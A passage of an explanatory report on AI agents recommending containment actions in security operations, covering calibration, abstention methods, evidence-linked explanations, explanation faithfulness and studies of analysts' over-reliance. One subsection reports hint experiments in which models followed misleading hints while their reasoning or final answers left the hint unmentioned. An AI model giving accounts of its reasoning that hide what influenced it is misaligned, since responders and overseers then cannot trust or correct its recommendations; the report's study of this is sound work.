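Barnes uses the word "calibration" for restraint in taking action. OpenSec does not ask the models for probabilities, so it can't show whether their confidence matches their accuracy. To measure calibration in that sense, an organisation groups past claims by their stated confidence and checks how many in each group turned out to be true. Here is an invented record of 200 recommendations, where "correct" means that the intruder really was on the recommended target:

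| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations in each group. Here it is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 10 points, compared with zero for a perfectly calibrated system. The error is largest where it does the most damage, because an organisation is most likely to execute high-confidence recommendations without review. If immediately isolating a payment server is justified only when the recommendation is more than 80% likely to be correct, a stated confidence of 95% seems well above the threshold, but the actual likelihood is only 80%.

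Confidence scores can be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which recommendations to check. The system was right in 145 of the 200 cases, so it would have a calibration error of zero if it reported 72.5% confidence every time, but its right and wrong recommendations would then have the same score.

The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The invented system scores 0.206, slightly worse than the 0.199 it would get by always claiming 72.5%. Its confidence carries information, since its 95% claims are right more often than its 60% claims, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit. If the organisation read "95%" as 80% and "80%" as 70%, the score would improve to 0.193. An organisation with a good record of past claims can therefore correct a system's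 confidence without changing the model.

Building that record is hard. If 95% of 200 settled cases are correct, the uncertainty is still about three percentage points either way. Someone also has to find out what happened in each case, including those where the responder rejected the recommendation. Otherwise, the record will cover only the cases that looked convincing. Each type of confidence (about the activity, the target and the action) needs its own record. The record also becomes unreliable if the mix of alerts changes. For example, a system whose confidence was calibrated on data full of real attacks will be overconfident in a SOC where almost every alert is false.

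There is little evidence on the confidence that models state for containment actions. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) includes a simulation of automatic response. When the system acted at a confidence of 0.8 or more, 2 of its 16 daily containment actions were wrongful. When it required 0.95, 1.3 of 14 were wrongful, or about 9%, compared with at most 5% for a calibrated system. The simulation covered only two days of data, so the excess could be due to chance. Raising the threshold also prevented about two correct actions for each wrongful one. In this simulation, stated confidence only partly distinguished wrongful actions from correct ones.

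### Abstaining when predictions disagree

A system can also estimate its own reliability without asking the model how confident it is. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a four-step method in which the system asks a model for several possible actions and holds back if the model's predictions about them disagree.

1. The system gives the model the logs, a description of the network and a list of the actions already taken. The model proposes several candidates for the next action. The experiments used three.
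2. The model looks ahead. For each candidate, it predicts how much longer the recovery would take after that action. The researchers measure recovery time as a number of further actions.
3. The system calculates how closely the predictions agree and converts the result into a consistency score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the system recommends the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains, obtains feedback on the action it would have chosen, adds the feedback to the model's prompt and starts again.

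The feedback can come from a security expert or a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network where the system can try the action safely.

The formula for the consistency score is

λ = exp(−(β / N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

where N is the number of candidates, Tᵢ is the predicted recovery time after candidate i, T̄ is the average of those predictions, and β sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. Hammar and colleagues used β = 0.9. In one of their examples, the candidates are to isolate a database server, block an address and update the firewall. If the predictions are 10, 12 and 11 further actions, the average is 11, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, and the score is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. If the predictions are 5, 60 and 120, the score is practically zero.

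The experiments used a threshold of 0.9, so the system would abstain in both examples. Three predictions can pass this threshold only if they differ by less than one action. If they are whole numbers, all three must be identical, and the rule then chooses among the tied candidates at random.

### What the guarantee covers

Hammar and colleagues set the threshold using 100 sets of candidate actions in which the system's preferred action was hallucinated, meaning that it wouldn't reduce the expected time to recovery. Such an action might patch a vulnerability that doesn't exist or shut down an unrelated machine. They ranked the sets by consistency score. To limit the risk to 5%, their formula takes the 96th-lowest score as the threshold.

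The proof uses ranks. If a new hallucinated case arises in the same way as the 100 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible positions among theirs. Only five of those positions are above the 96th score, so the chance that the system acts on the new case is 5/101, just under 5%.

The guarantee therefore limits how often the system acts when its preferred action is bad. It doesn't limit how often an action is bad when the system acts, which is what a responder looking at a recommendation wants to know. The second figure depends on how often the model proposes bad actions in the first place. Suppose that the system passes 5% of bad candidates and 60% of good ones:

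| Out of 1,000 preferred actions | Bad ones that pass | Good ones that pass | Share of recommendations that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 bad, 700 good | 15 | 420 | 3% |
| 800 bad, 200 good | 40 | 120 | 25% |

The guarantee holds equally in both rows, yet in one of them a quarter of the recommendations are bad.

The proof also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are independent and come from the same distribution. A new intrusion technique or a change to the network can break that assumption. The method's feedback loop may also break it, because the model writes later candidates in response to feedback that it did not have for the first ones. Each new attempt is also another chance for a bad action to pass. If each of three bad attempts independently had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 14%.

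Hammar and colleagues also prove that the loop's average shortfall from the best available action shrinks towards zero as feedback accumulates. They assume that the model updates its choices like an ideal statistical learner and that the feedback is correct on average. In their tests, improvement levelled off after about eight rounds of feedback, which could be too slow during an attack if each round requires an expert.

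### Measured results

The researchers tested the method on 25 incidents from four public datasets, using a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1-14B that they had trained further on incident response. The method needed an average of 12.02 actions to complete the recovery, compared with 16.21 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three larger models they tested. The larger models had neither the extra training nor the feedback, so this comparison provides little evidence about abstention.

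A better test of abstention is to remove it and leave the rest of the system unchanged. When Hammar and colleagues did this, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. Abstention therefore prevented about two thirds of these errors, but it required an average of 2.24 requests for feedback, about half of which (1.13) were unnecessary. The incidents were all real attacks, and the feedback was a written explanation of why the proposed action would or wouldn't work. An organisation would need an expert or a very accurate digital twin to supply the same information.

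The same team's *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) tests a system that looks ahead but cannot abstain. It needed 13.46 actions on average, compared with 20.87 when it took the model's first suggestion. About 8.4% of its actions were still ineffective, and 3% of its recoveries failed. The researchers prove that looking ahead will reject hallucinated actions if at least one candidate is sound and the difference in recovery time between good and bad actions is large enough relative to the model's prediction error. A model that badly misjudges what its actions do can therefore rank a harmful action first.

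### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

The consistency score compares predicted recovery times, not the systems or accounts the actions target. Suppose a model proposes three candidate actions, which are isolating the laptop, isolating the payment server and disabling the account, and predicts six further actions after each. The score is a perfect 1, even though the three would disrupt the company very differently. Sound candidates can also have different recovery times, which can lower the score and helps explain the unnecessary requests for feedback.

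Agreement is also weak evidence when all the answers share a cause of error. Suppose 40% of a model's candidates are bad. If errors were spread evenly across incidents, all three candidates would be bad in 0.4³, or 6.4%, of incidents. But if the model misreads 40% of incidents completely and handles the rest perfectly, all three will be bad in 40% of incidents. Asking the model again can't reveal the problem, because it makes the same mistake every time.

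Several of the failures described above would produce this pattern. Planted text would be in the prompt for every candidate, and an address that a search had dropped would be missing from every prompt. A habit like GPT-5.2's tendency to block billing domains might also recur in every answer. In the finance employee's case, an old log links the payment server to the intruder's address. The model could propose isolating that server all three times, with identical predictions, and the system would pass the recommendation on. Someone would find the error only by checking which machine held the address at 02:10.

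## What should the explanation contain, and is it the real reason?

An explanation should point the responder to the facts that matter and to the records where she can verify them. For example, she can check which machine held an address at 02:10 only if she knows that the recommendation depends on that address. The facts in the explanation may not be the system's actual reason for the recommendation, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

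### What the responder needs to know

Suppose an AI agent recommends isolating the payment server. The responder has to decide whether an attack is under way, whether it involves this server, and whether isolating the server is worth the disruption.

To judge whether there is an attack, the analyst needs a claim specific enough to be disproved, the evidence for it and the evidence against it. Each piece of evidence needs a source and a time, so that she can open the record and see the order of events. The evidence against matters because an agent that searches for signs of an attack will mostly return signs of an attack. Finding no innocent explanation is informative only if the agent searched for one.

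She needs an exact identifier to judge the target, since names can be ambiguous and addresses out of date. To judge whether isolation is worthwhile, she needs the four quantities in the containment threshold: severity, confidence, expected effect and disruption. She also needs to know how to undo the action, because that determines how long a mistake would last.

The analyst may have time for only one check before she decides, so the explanation should name the finding that would change the recommendation. She can then look for that finding first.

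### A weak and a strong explanation

In the invented case, it is now 02:24, and the agent recommends isolating the payment server. A weak explanation might read:

> Critical threat detected. The payment server shows behaviour consistent with lateral movement (confidence 94%). Isolate it immediately to protect the business.

Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from one machine to another. Here is a strong explanation, compared with the weak one line by line:

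| Item | Strong explanation | Weak explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An intruder is using the finance employee's account on the payment server | "Behaviour consistent with lateral movement", which would also fit an employee working late |
| Evidence, with source and time | 02:10, sign-in log: remote session on her laptop from an address new to her account. 02:16, server login log: her account connects. 02:19, server's endpoint agent: a new scheduled task appears | Nothing |
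| Evidence against | Her account has permission to use the server. The payments team sometimes schedules tasks at night. No unusual outgoing traffic by 02:23 | Nothing |
| Severity | About $1,000,000 if the attack continues | "Critical" |
| Confidence | 90% that this is an attack; 70% that it is an attack and has reached this server | 94%, but unclear of what |
| Target | PAY-01, device ID 7f3a, matched to the login log by ID | "The payment server", though the company may have two |
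| Expected effect | Cuts remote sessions and outgoing traffic, preventing about 80% of the loss. Her email session stays open | "Protect the business" |
| Disruption | Card payments stop, at a cost of about $200,000 | Nothing |
| How to undo it | One click reconnects the server; staff must rerun failed payments | Nothing |
| What would change it | If the payments team created the 02:19 task, the 70% falls to about 28%. End the session and leave the server online | Nothing |

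The strong explanation lets the responder end the suspicious session and phone the payments team, while the weak one leaves her to either trust the agent or start her own investigation. For this server, a review is worth the delay when confidence is between about 7% and 80%, so the strong explanation's 70% justifies the call. The weak explanation's 94% would seem to justify isolating the server without calling first.

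The strong explanation takes longer to read, and experiments are needed to test whether such detail improves people's decisions. A language model could also have made up every line of it without opening a log, so a careful reader has to ask whether the facts are true, whether they support the action, and whether the recommendation was based on them.

### Are the facts true?

A language model can get the facts of an incident wrong even when it has all the notes. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the investigation notes from 50 closed Google incidents, ten each of cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. They asked it to summarize each incident in two or three sentences. Google security analysts then read the notes and compared the AI summary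 with the one a colleague had written at the time, with the two shown in random order.

Fifteen of the study's 18 analysts made these comparisons, 211 in total. They preferred the human summary in 61% of them. They reported factual errors in the AI summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and missing details in 73 (35%), but reported factual errors in the human summary in only 9 (4%). These counts include only problems that analysts mentioned when explaining their preferences, so the true rates could be higher.

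Some of the errors could have affected a containment decision. One AI summary implied that security software had stopped malware before it ran, when its first stage had already run. A responder who believed that summary might leave an infected machine online. Another summary presented a guess about how a key had leaked as a finding. A third implied that a machine was running a machine learning model, which made the machine seem more important than it was.

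The task differed from explaining a live recommendation because the incidents were already over. The prompt also included an instruction to avoid technical words and dates, which may account for some of the missing details. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. But the task was easier in one respect, because the notes already contained everything the summary needed.

In a second experiment, analysts edited 75 AI drafts and corrected at least one factual error in 59% of them. Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). So an unreliable draft can become a better summary than a person would have written alone, if someone checks it. Reading the notes and editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but this difference could be due to chance. One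 analyst complained that when the AI had made things up, checking its draft took longer than starting again.

### Linking each statement to a record

Checking is quicker when each statement comes with a reference to its evidence. The malware analysis system that Kekatos and colleagues describe does this in four steps:

1. The software turns the evidence from the sandbox into separate records, each with an identifier and a status. A record is "corroborated" if at least one source outside the sandbox also reports the item. It is "attested" if only the sandbox reports it but the evidence is a behaviour or another strong, direct observation. It is "observed" if only the sandbox reports it and the evidence is weak, such as an address that the malware merely contacted.
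2. A language model receives these records instead of the raw log. It writes a summary and cites the identifiers of the records that support each statement.
3. The software looks up the identifiers. It keeps a statement if all of its citations exist, labels it as unsupported if it has no citations, and deletes it if any citation refers to a record that doesn't exist.
4. An analyst approves, edits or rejects the result.

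Each statement inherits the status of its evidence. In one example, the system analysed AgentTesla, a program that steals information. A public malware collection confirmed the file's fingerprint, so that record was corroborated. The program's techniques were attested, and the addresses it contacted were only observed. A statement that relied only on one of those addresses would also be marked observed, the weakest status, as a warning to the responder not to block the address on that basis. For this sample, 15 of the summary's 16 statements cited existing records.

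The results for all 35 samples were much worse. Of 437 statements, 121 (27.7%) cited existing records, 263 (60.2%) cited nothing, and 53 (12.1%) cited at least one record that did not exist. The unsupported and deleted statements came mostly from the 24 samples that had produced the least evidence. For the other 11, the model cited existing records in 79% of statements. It apparently kept making claims even when it had little evidence.

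### Do the facts support the action?

Looking up an identifier confirms that a record exists but not that it supports the statement citing it. For example, a claim that some malware steals passwords could cite the record of the file's fingerprint. If that record were genuine and corroborated, the claim would receive the same status, even though a fingerprint match shows only that someone has seen the file before. Kekatos and colleagues report that an analyst's light check found no unsupported claims among the statements with valid citations, but they acknowledge that this was not a full study.

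Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose that before the agent in the strong explanation found the scheduled task, it was 28% confident that an intruder was on the payment server. That is odds of 0.28 to 0.72, or about 0.39. If such a task appears in 60% of intrusions like this one and on 10% of ordinary nights, finding it multiplies the odds by 6, to about 2.33. This corresponds to the 70% in the explanation.

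But if the payments team schedules tasks on 40% of nights, the ratio is 1.5 and the confidence rises to only 37%. The same task then no longer justifies isolation, because with the costs assumed for this server, isolating it is better than just ending the session only above about 66% confidence. An explanation that cites the task should therefore also give the usual frequency of such tasks, which the responder can't work out from the record itself.

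A fact can also support a different action from the recommended one. The unfamiliar sign-in at 02:10 is a good reason to disable the employee's account, but it is weak evidence of whether the intruder has reached the payment server.

### Did the facts drive the recommendation?

An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the recommendation. A system might recommend isolating the payment server because its name contains the word "payment", then cite the login log, which happens to support the same action. That explanation would be unfaithful even if every fact in it were true and relevant.

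Feature attribution is one way to look for the real reasons. It divides a model's score among its inputs, so it suits alert classifiers that turn a fixed list of inputs into a score. SHAP, a common method, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a model scores an alert at 10% with no warning signs, 30% with only the unfamiliar sign-in, 40% with only the script and 90% with both. The sign-in adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 35 points. The script's is 45 points, and the two values plus the initial 10% add up to the 90% score.

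If the employee confirms that the sign-in was hers, the score falls 50 points, from 90% to 40%, though a responder could easily misread the 35 as the size of the drop. The drop is larger because the two signs together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of the alert, records the model's score for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. That sum treats the inputs as independent, which they are not in this example.

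Neither method shows that anyone did anything wrong. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between inputs and predictions and cannot prove malicious intent on their own.

Attribution methods can also give conflicting results. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, applied seven of them to a sequence of ten log events that a model had flagged as abnormal. Three methods gave the most weight to the first event, the start of a data transfer, while others scored it as evidence that the sequence was normal. A security expert with more than ten years' experience thought this event should not have ranked highly. The expert's opinion doesn't settle which method was right, because the model may have relied on an irrelevant event, in which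 case a faithful explanation would look wrong to an expert.

A better test is to change the inputs and see how the model's output changes. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues did this with 2,000 alerts from the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology. They replaced random groups of inputs with neutral values and measured how closely the change in the model's score correlated with the weight each attribution method had given the group, with 1 being a perfect match. DeepLIFT, which compares activity inside the neural network with a reference case, averaged 0.76. LIME and SHAP, the two most familiar methods, were only moderately faithful to this model, averaging 0.42 and 0.40. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.18.

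Kalakoti and colleagues also had analysts name the five inputs that matter most. On average, DeepLIFT's top five included between three and four of them, and SHAP's between two and three. One of the analysts' five inputs was a label from another program that marks alerts as unusual. A responder who learns that this label raised the score still doesn't know what happened on the network. The researchers had removed the time of each alert from the data, so no attribution method could have pointed to an odd hour such as 02:10.

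*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) recommends translating weights into plain descriptions, for example that a camera sent an unusual number of connection requests to many destinations. It also warns that computing the explanation can delay the response. Attribution is harder to use with a language-model agent, which may read thousands of words of logs and choose its next search partway through, because a weight for every word would be little help to a responder.

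### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have produced a different result. Bhusal and colleagues examined one method that explained an abnormal log sequence by replacing an error with the event that would normally occur there, a successful verification. This lets an analyst see what went wrong and what should have happened.

The last line of the strong explanation is a counterfactual that names a finding that would change the recommendation. Engineers can test it by adding a record showing that the payments team created the task and rerunning the agent. If the agent still recommends isolation, the explanation was wrong about what the agent would do.

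*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same test to counterfactuals that language models write about their own predictions. A counterfactual is faithful if the stated change flips the model's prediction. The study separately measures how small the change is and whether it involves evidence that people consider relevant. For example, if renaming PAY-01 to TEST-01 is enough to change the recommendation, the counterfactual is small and faithful, but it shows that the recommendation depended on a name, which is a bad reason. This kind of test could reveal GPT-5.2's apparent tendency to block harmless domains whose names suggest billing.

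A single rerun isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this. Suppose an agent recommends isolating the server in 9 of 10 runs with the scheduled task in its evidence. If that falls to 2 of 10 without the task, the task clearly matters, but a fall to 7 of 10 could easily be chance. Twenty runs may take too long during an attack, so engineers would mainly run this test before deployment or after an incident.

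### Do written reasons report what influenced the model?

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which a responder may be able to read. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. Researchers have tested written reasoning by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it.

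Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice exam questions to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. One type of hint only reordered the options, so the main analysis covers the five that added text:

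| Hint | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
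| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better.

The two hints that models acknowledged least have close parallels in a SOC. An agent may read its own earlier verdict in an incident ticket, or a senior analyst's comment that the payment server is probably the source. It could adopt either conclusion and then justify it by citing only the logs. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment used exam questions rather than containment decisions.

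Even when a model's reasoning mentions a hint, its final answer often does not. In a rougher keyword analysis, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. Hint-related words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. A security product that displays only the agent's final summary may therefore hide much of what the model disclosed in its reasoning.

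Acknowledgement rates depend heavily on the method. When Young used keyword matching followed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. An earlier Anthropic study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge used a broader definition. Even at the highest overall rate, 82.6%, about one influenced answer in six contained no acknowledgement.

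*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect on its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers how an unmentioned hint could work, including as a slight bias that builds up over many steps. For example, a senior analyst's comment might lead an agent to search the payment server's logs first and interpret each ambiguous entry as hostile. The agent's account of those entries would then be accurate but incomplete, because it would leave out why the agent interpreted them that way.

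### When the real reason matters

For a single decision, a responder may need evidence she can check more than the agent's true reasons. If the login log shows the intruder on the payment server and the payments team did not create the scheduled task, there is a good case for isolating the server, whatever led the agent to recommend it.

Unlike a proof, which contains everything a reader needs to judge it, an explanation of an incident is a selection of facts. An agent that suspected the server because of its name might cite three genuine records and leave out a fourth, an approved maintenance request that explains the task. Each cited fact would pass a check, but the recommendation would still be wrong. Checkable grounds are therefore enough only if the responder can also search the underlying records for what the agent left out.

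A responder cannot reliably predict an agent's next mistake from its past recommendations and the evidence it cited. Suppose two agents recommended the right action in ten past incidents and cited the same evidence, but one relied on login records and the other on the server's name. A responder who checked all ten cases would find no difference between them, yet the agent that relied on the name might isolate the server the next time a harmless job ran on it. Engineers also need to know the real cause of such an error to correct it. If they improve the login records when the agent is reacting to the name, the error will return.

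*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, and concludes that models' explanations of themselves do help. This finding is compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still improve predictions on average.

An organisation could run a similar test before it lets an agent contain systems without approval. Engineers would show some reviewers the agent's recommendation with its explanation and others the recommendation alone. Both groups would predict whether the agent would still isolate the payment server if the server had a different name, the same activity happened at noon, or the 02:16 login were missing. The engineers would then run the agent on each version to check the predictions. If the reviewers who saw the explanation predicted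 no better than the others, the organisation should not treat the agent's explanations as evidence of how it will handle the next incident.

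## Do explanations help responders decide better?

A responder can read an accurate, faithful explanation and still make the wrong decision. She may skim it, or take its detail as a sign that the system must be right. Experiments on AI advice have found that some explanations improve decisions, some make no difference, and some lead people to accept more bad advice. Few of these experiments involved security, and those that did tested people on classifying alerts, not on approving containment.

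### Agreement, trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

Researchers measure the effect of an explanation in several ways, and the results can point in different directions:

- Agreement is how often people accept the system's recommendation.
- Trust is how much confidence people report having in the system, usually in a questionnaire.
- Accuracy is how often people's final decisions are right.
- Appropriate reliance means accepting the recommendations that are right and rejecting those that are wrong.

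Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Some researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which makes reliance easier to measure. For example, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) counts how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is correct.

Over-reliance is one part of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking or to overlook what it missed. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises the usual distinction between errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system didn't flag. For a responder, isolating a healthy server on an agent's advice is an error of commission, and leaving an infected laptop online because the agent never mentioned it is an error of omission.

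In an invented example, responders review 100 containment recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without explanations and then with them. With explanations, their trust rises but their accuracy falls.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–100) | 60 | 75 |
| Right recommendations approved (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations approved (of 20) | 5 | 15 |
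| Agreement | 75% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 81% |

With the explanations, responders correctly approve six more actions but wrongly approve ten more. They are barely more accurate than if they had approved everything, yet a vendor could truthfully report that explanations raised trust and agreement.

Accuracy can also mislead, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose every recommendation is to isolate a payment server, with the costs assumed earlier. Rejecting a correct isolation costs a net $600,000, and approving a wrong one costs $200,000. The mistakes add up to $7.0 million without explanations and $5.4 million with them, so the decisions made with explanations cost less even though they are less accurate. Approving everything would cost even less, $4.0 million, because these reviewers reject too many correct isolations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC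 Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there is little research on how different ways of signalling trustworthiness affect analysts' decisions, particularly when the costs of errors are unequal.

### Four styles of explanation in a security dashboard

The closest experiment to a responder's work is small. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendations. Rajhans is a manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each of them classified 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive, with four alerts in each style:

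- The confidence display used bars and colours to show how likely the AI considered its answer.
- The written rationale gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion in two or three sentences.
- The counterfactual described what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. Some alerts had sliders for trying out other values.
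- The hybrid showed a confidence bar and let the participant open a written rationale beneath it.

| | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Judgements changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

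The workload score comes from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Counterfactuals were the most demanding style, and participants spent an average of seven seconds per alert inspecting them. The hybrid was less demanding and at least as accurate. The four-point difference in accuracy between the two, about four of the 96 decisions made with each style, was not statistically significant. Both styles did significantly better than the confidence display or the written rationale alone.

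The hybrid's result is surprising because its only two components, a confidence display and a written rationale, scored 65% and 71% on their own. Participants may have read the rationale more carefully when they chose to open it, but the experiment did not test this.

Every participant saw an explanation with every alert, so the results cannot show whether any of the styles was better than no explanation. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI was wrong. If it was right on 90% of the alerts, participants who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%, better than they did with any of the four styles. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. It shows that participants trusted the hybrid most but does not show whether their trust matched the system's reliability. Rajhans observed that novices sometimes accepted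 the written rationales uncritically.

Classifying alerts also differs from approving containment. A participant who correctly classifies an alert about the finance employee's account as a real threat still has to decide whether to isolate her laptop, isolate the payment server or end a session.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), another small study, tested an assistant that offers evidence without a recommendation. Its 13 participants, who were not security experts, classified network intrusions. The assistant suggested which information to look at, and the interface showed evidence for and against each type of intrusion. When the assistant made suggestions only once, at the start, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. Results were mixed when participants and the assistant exchanged suggestions repeatedly. The improvement may have come mostly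 from the assistant's selection of information rather than from showing evidence on both sides.

### When explanations increase over-reliance

The best-known experiments on over-reliance are older and larger, and they tested members of the public with simpler or simulated AI systems. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies in which 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

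Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They often improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit beyond the AI's confidence figure.

Bansal and colleagues deliberately used an AI about as accurate as the participants. In many earlier studies that credited explanations with improving decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than they did with its help. Anything that persuades people to agree with a more accurate AI will raise their accuracy, even if they ignore what the explanation says. The same effect could account for some of the differences between Rajhans's four styles, since the AI's accuracy is unknown.

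In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer. This made participants less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, but they did better overall when they saw only the evidence for the AI's choice. The researchers then showed the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low, which produced no significant improvement either. Evidence against an attack may still be worth including in a containment explanation because a responder can check it, but these results suggest that simply including it may not help much.

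### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four possible exits from a maze was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

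On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much quicker than solving the maze. Written directions along the same path did not help, because participants had to trace each step themselves. In an exploratory test, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer paid 50 cents rather than one cent.

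These results suggest that a link to the 02:16 login record is more useful to a responder than another sentence describing the login. However, an agent's explanation can leave out a record that matters, whereas a path through a maze contains everything a person needs to check it. The blue path also depended on the researchers knowing where the error was, and a security product that could locate the error in its own recommendation could correct it.

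### What analysts kept and deleted in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from real security work, based on 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's SOC. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and used what they learned to build an AI assistant, the Companion. It investigates a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert, by searching logs and outside threat databases, then drafts the report that an analyst files to close the ticket. The Companion can only read data, so it cannot carry out containment actions itself.

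In the final months, six other analysts used the Companion voluntarily on tickets they chose. The researchers compared its drafts for 108 tickets with the reports the analysts filed. The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text in 98 reports, including 35 in which they used it verbatim, and wrote the other 10 from scratch. They kept the Companion's verdict in 72 cases. In 34 reports, they deleted the recommended action and recommended none. In 20 tickets, they pasted in almost the whole draft and made no substantive change except to the recommendation.

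| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Recommended action deleted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The benign drafts recommended no action. In the other 70, analysts deleted the recommended action nearly half the time but usually kept the evidence. An organisation that measured only how much text its analysts reused would miss this disagreement.

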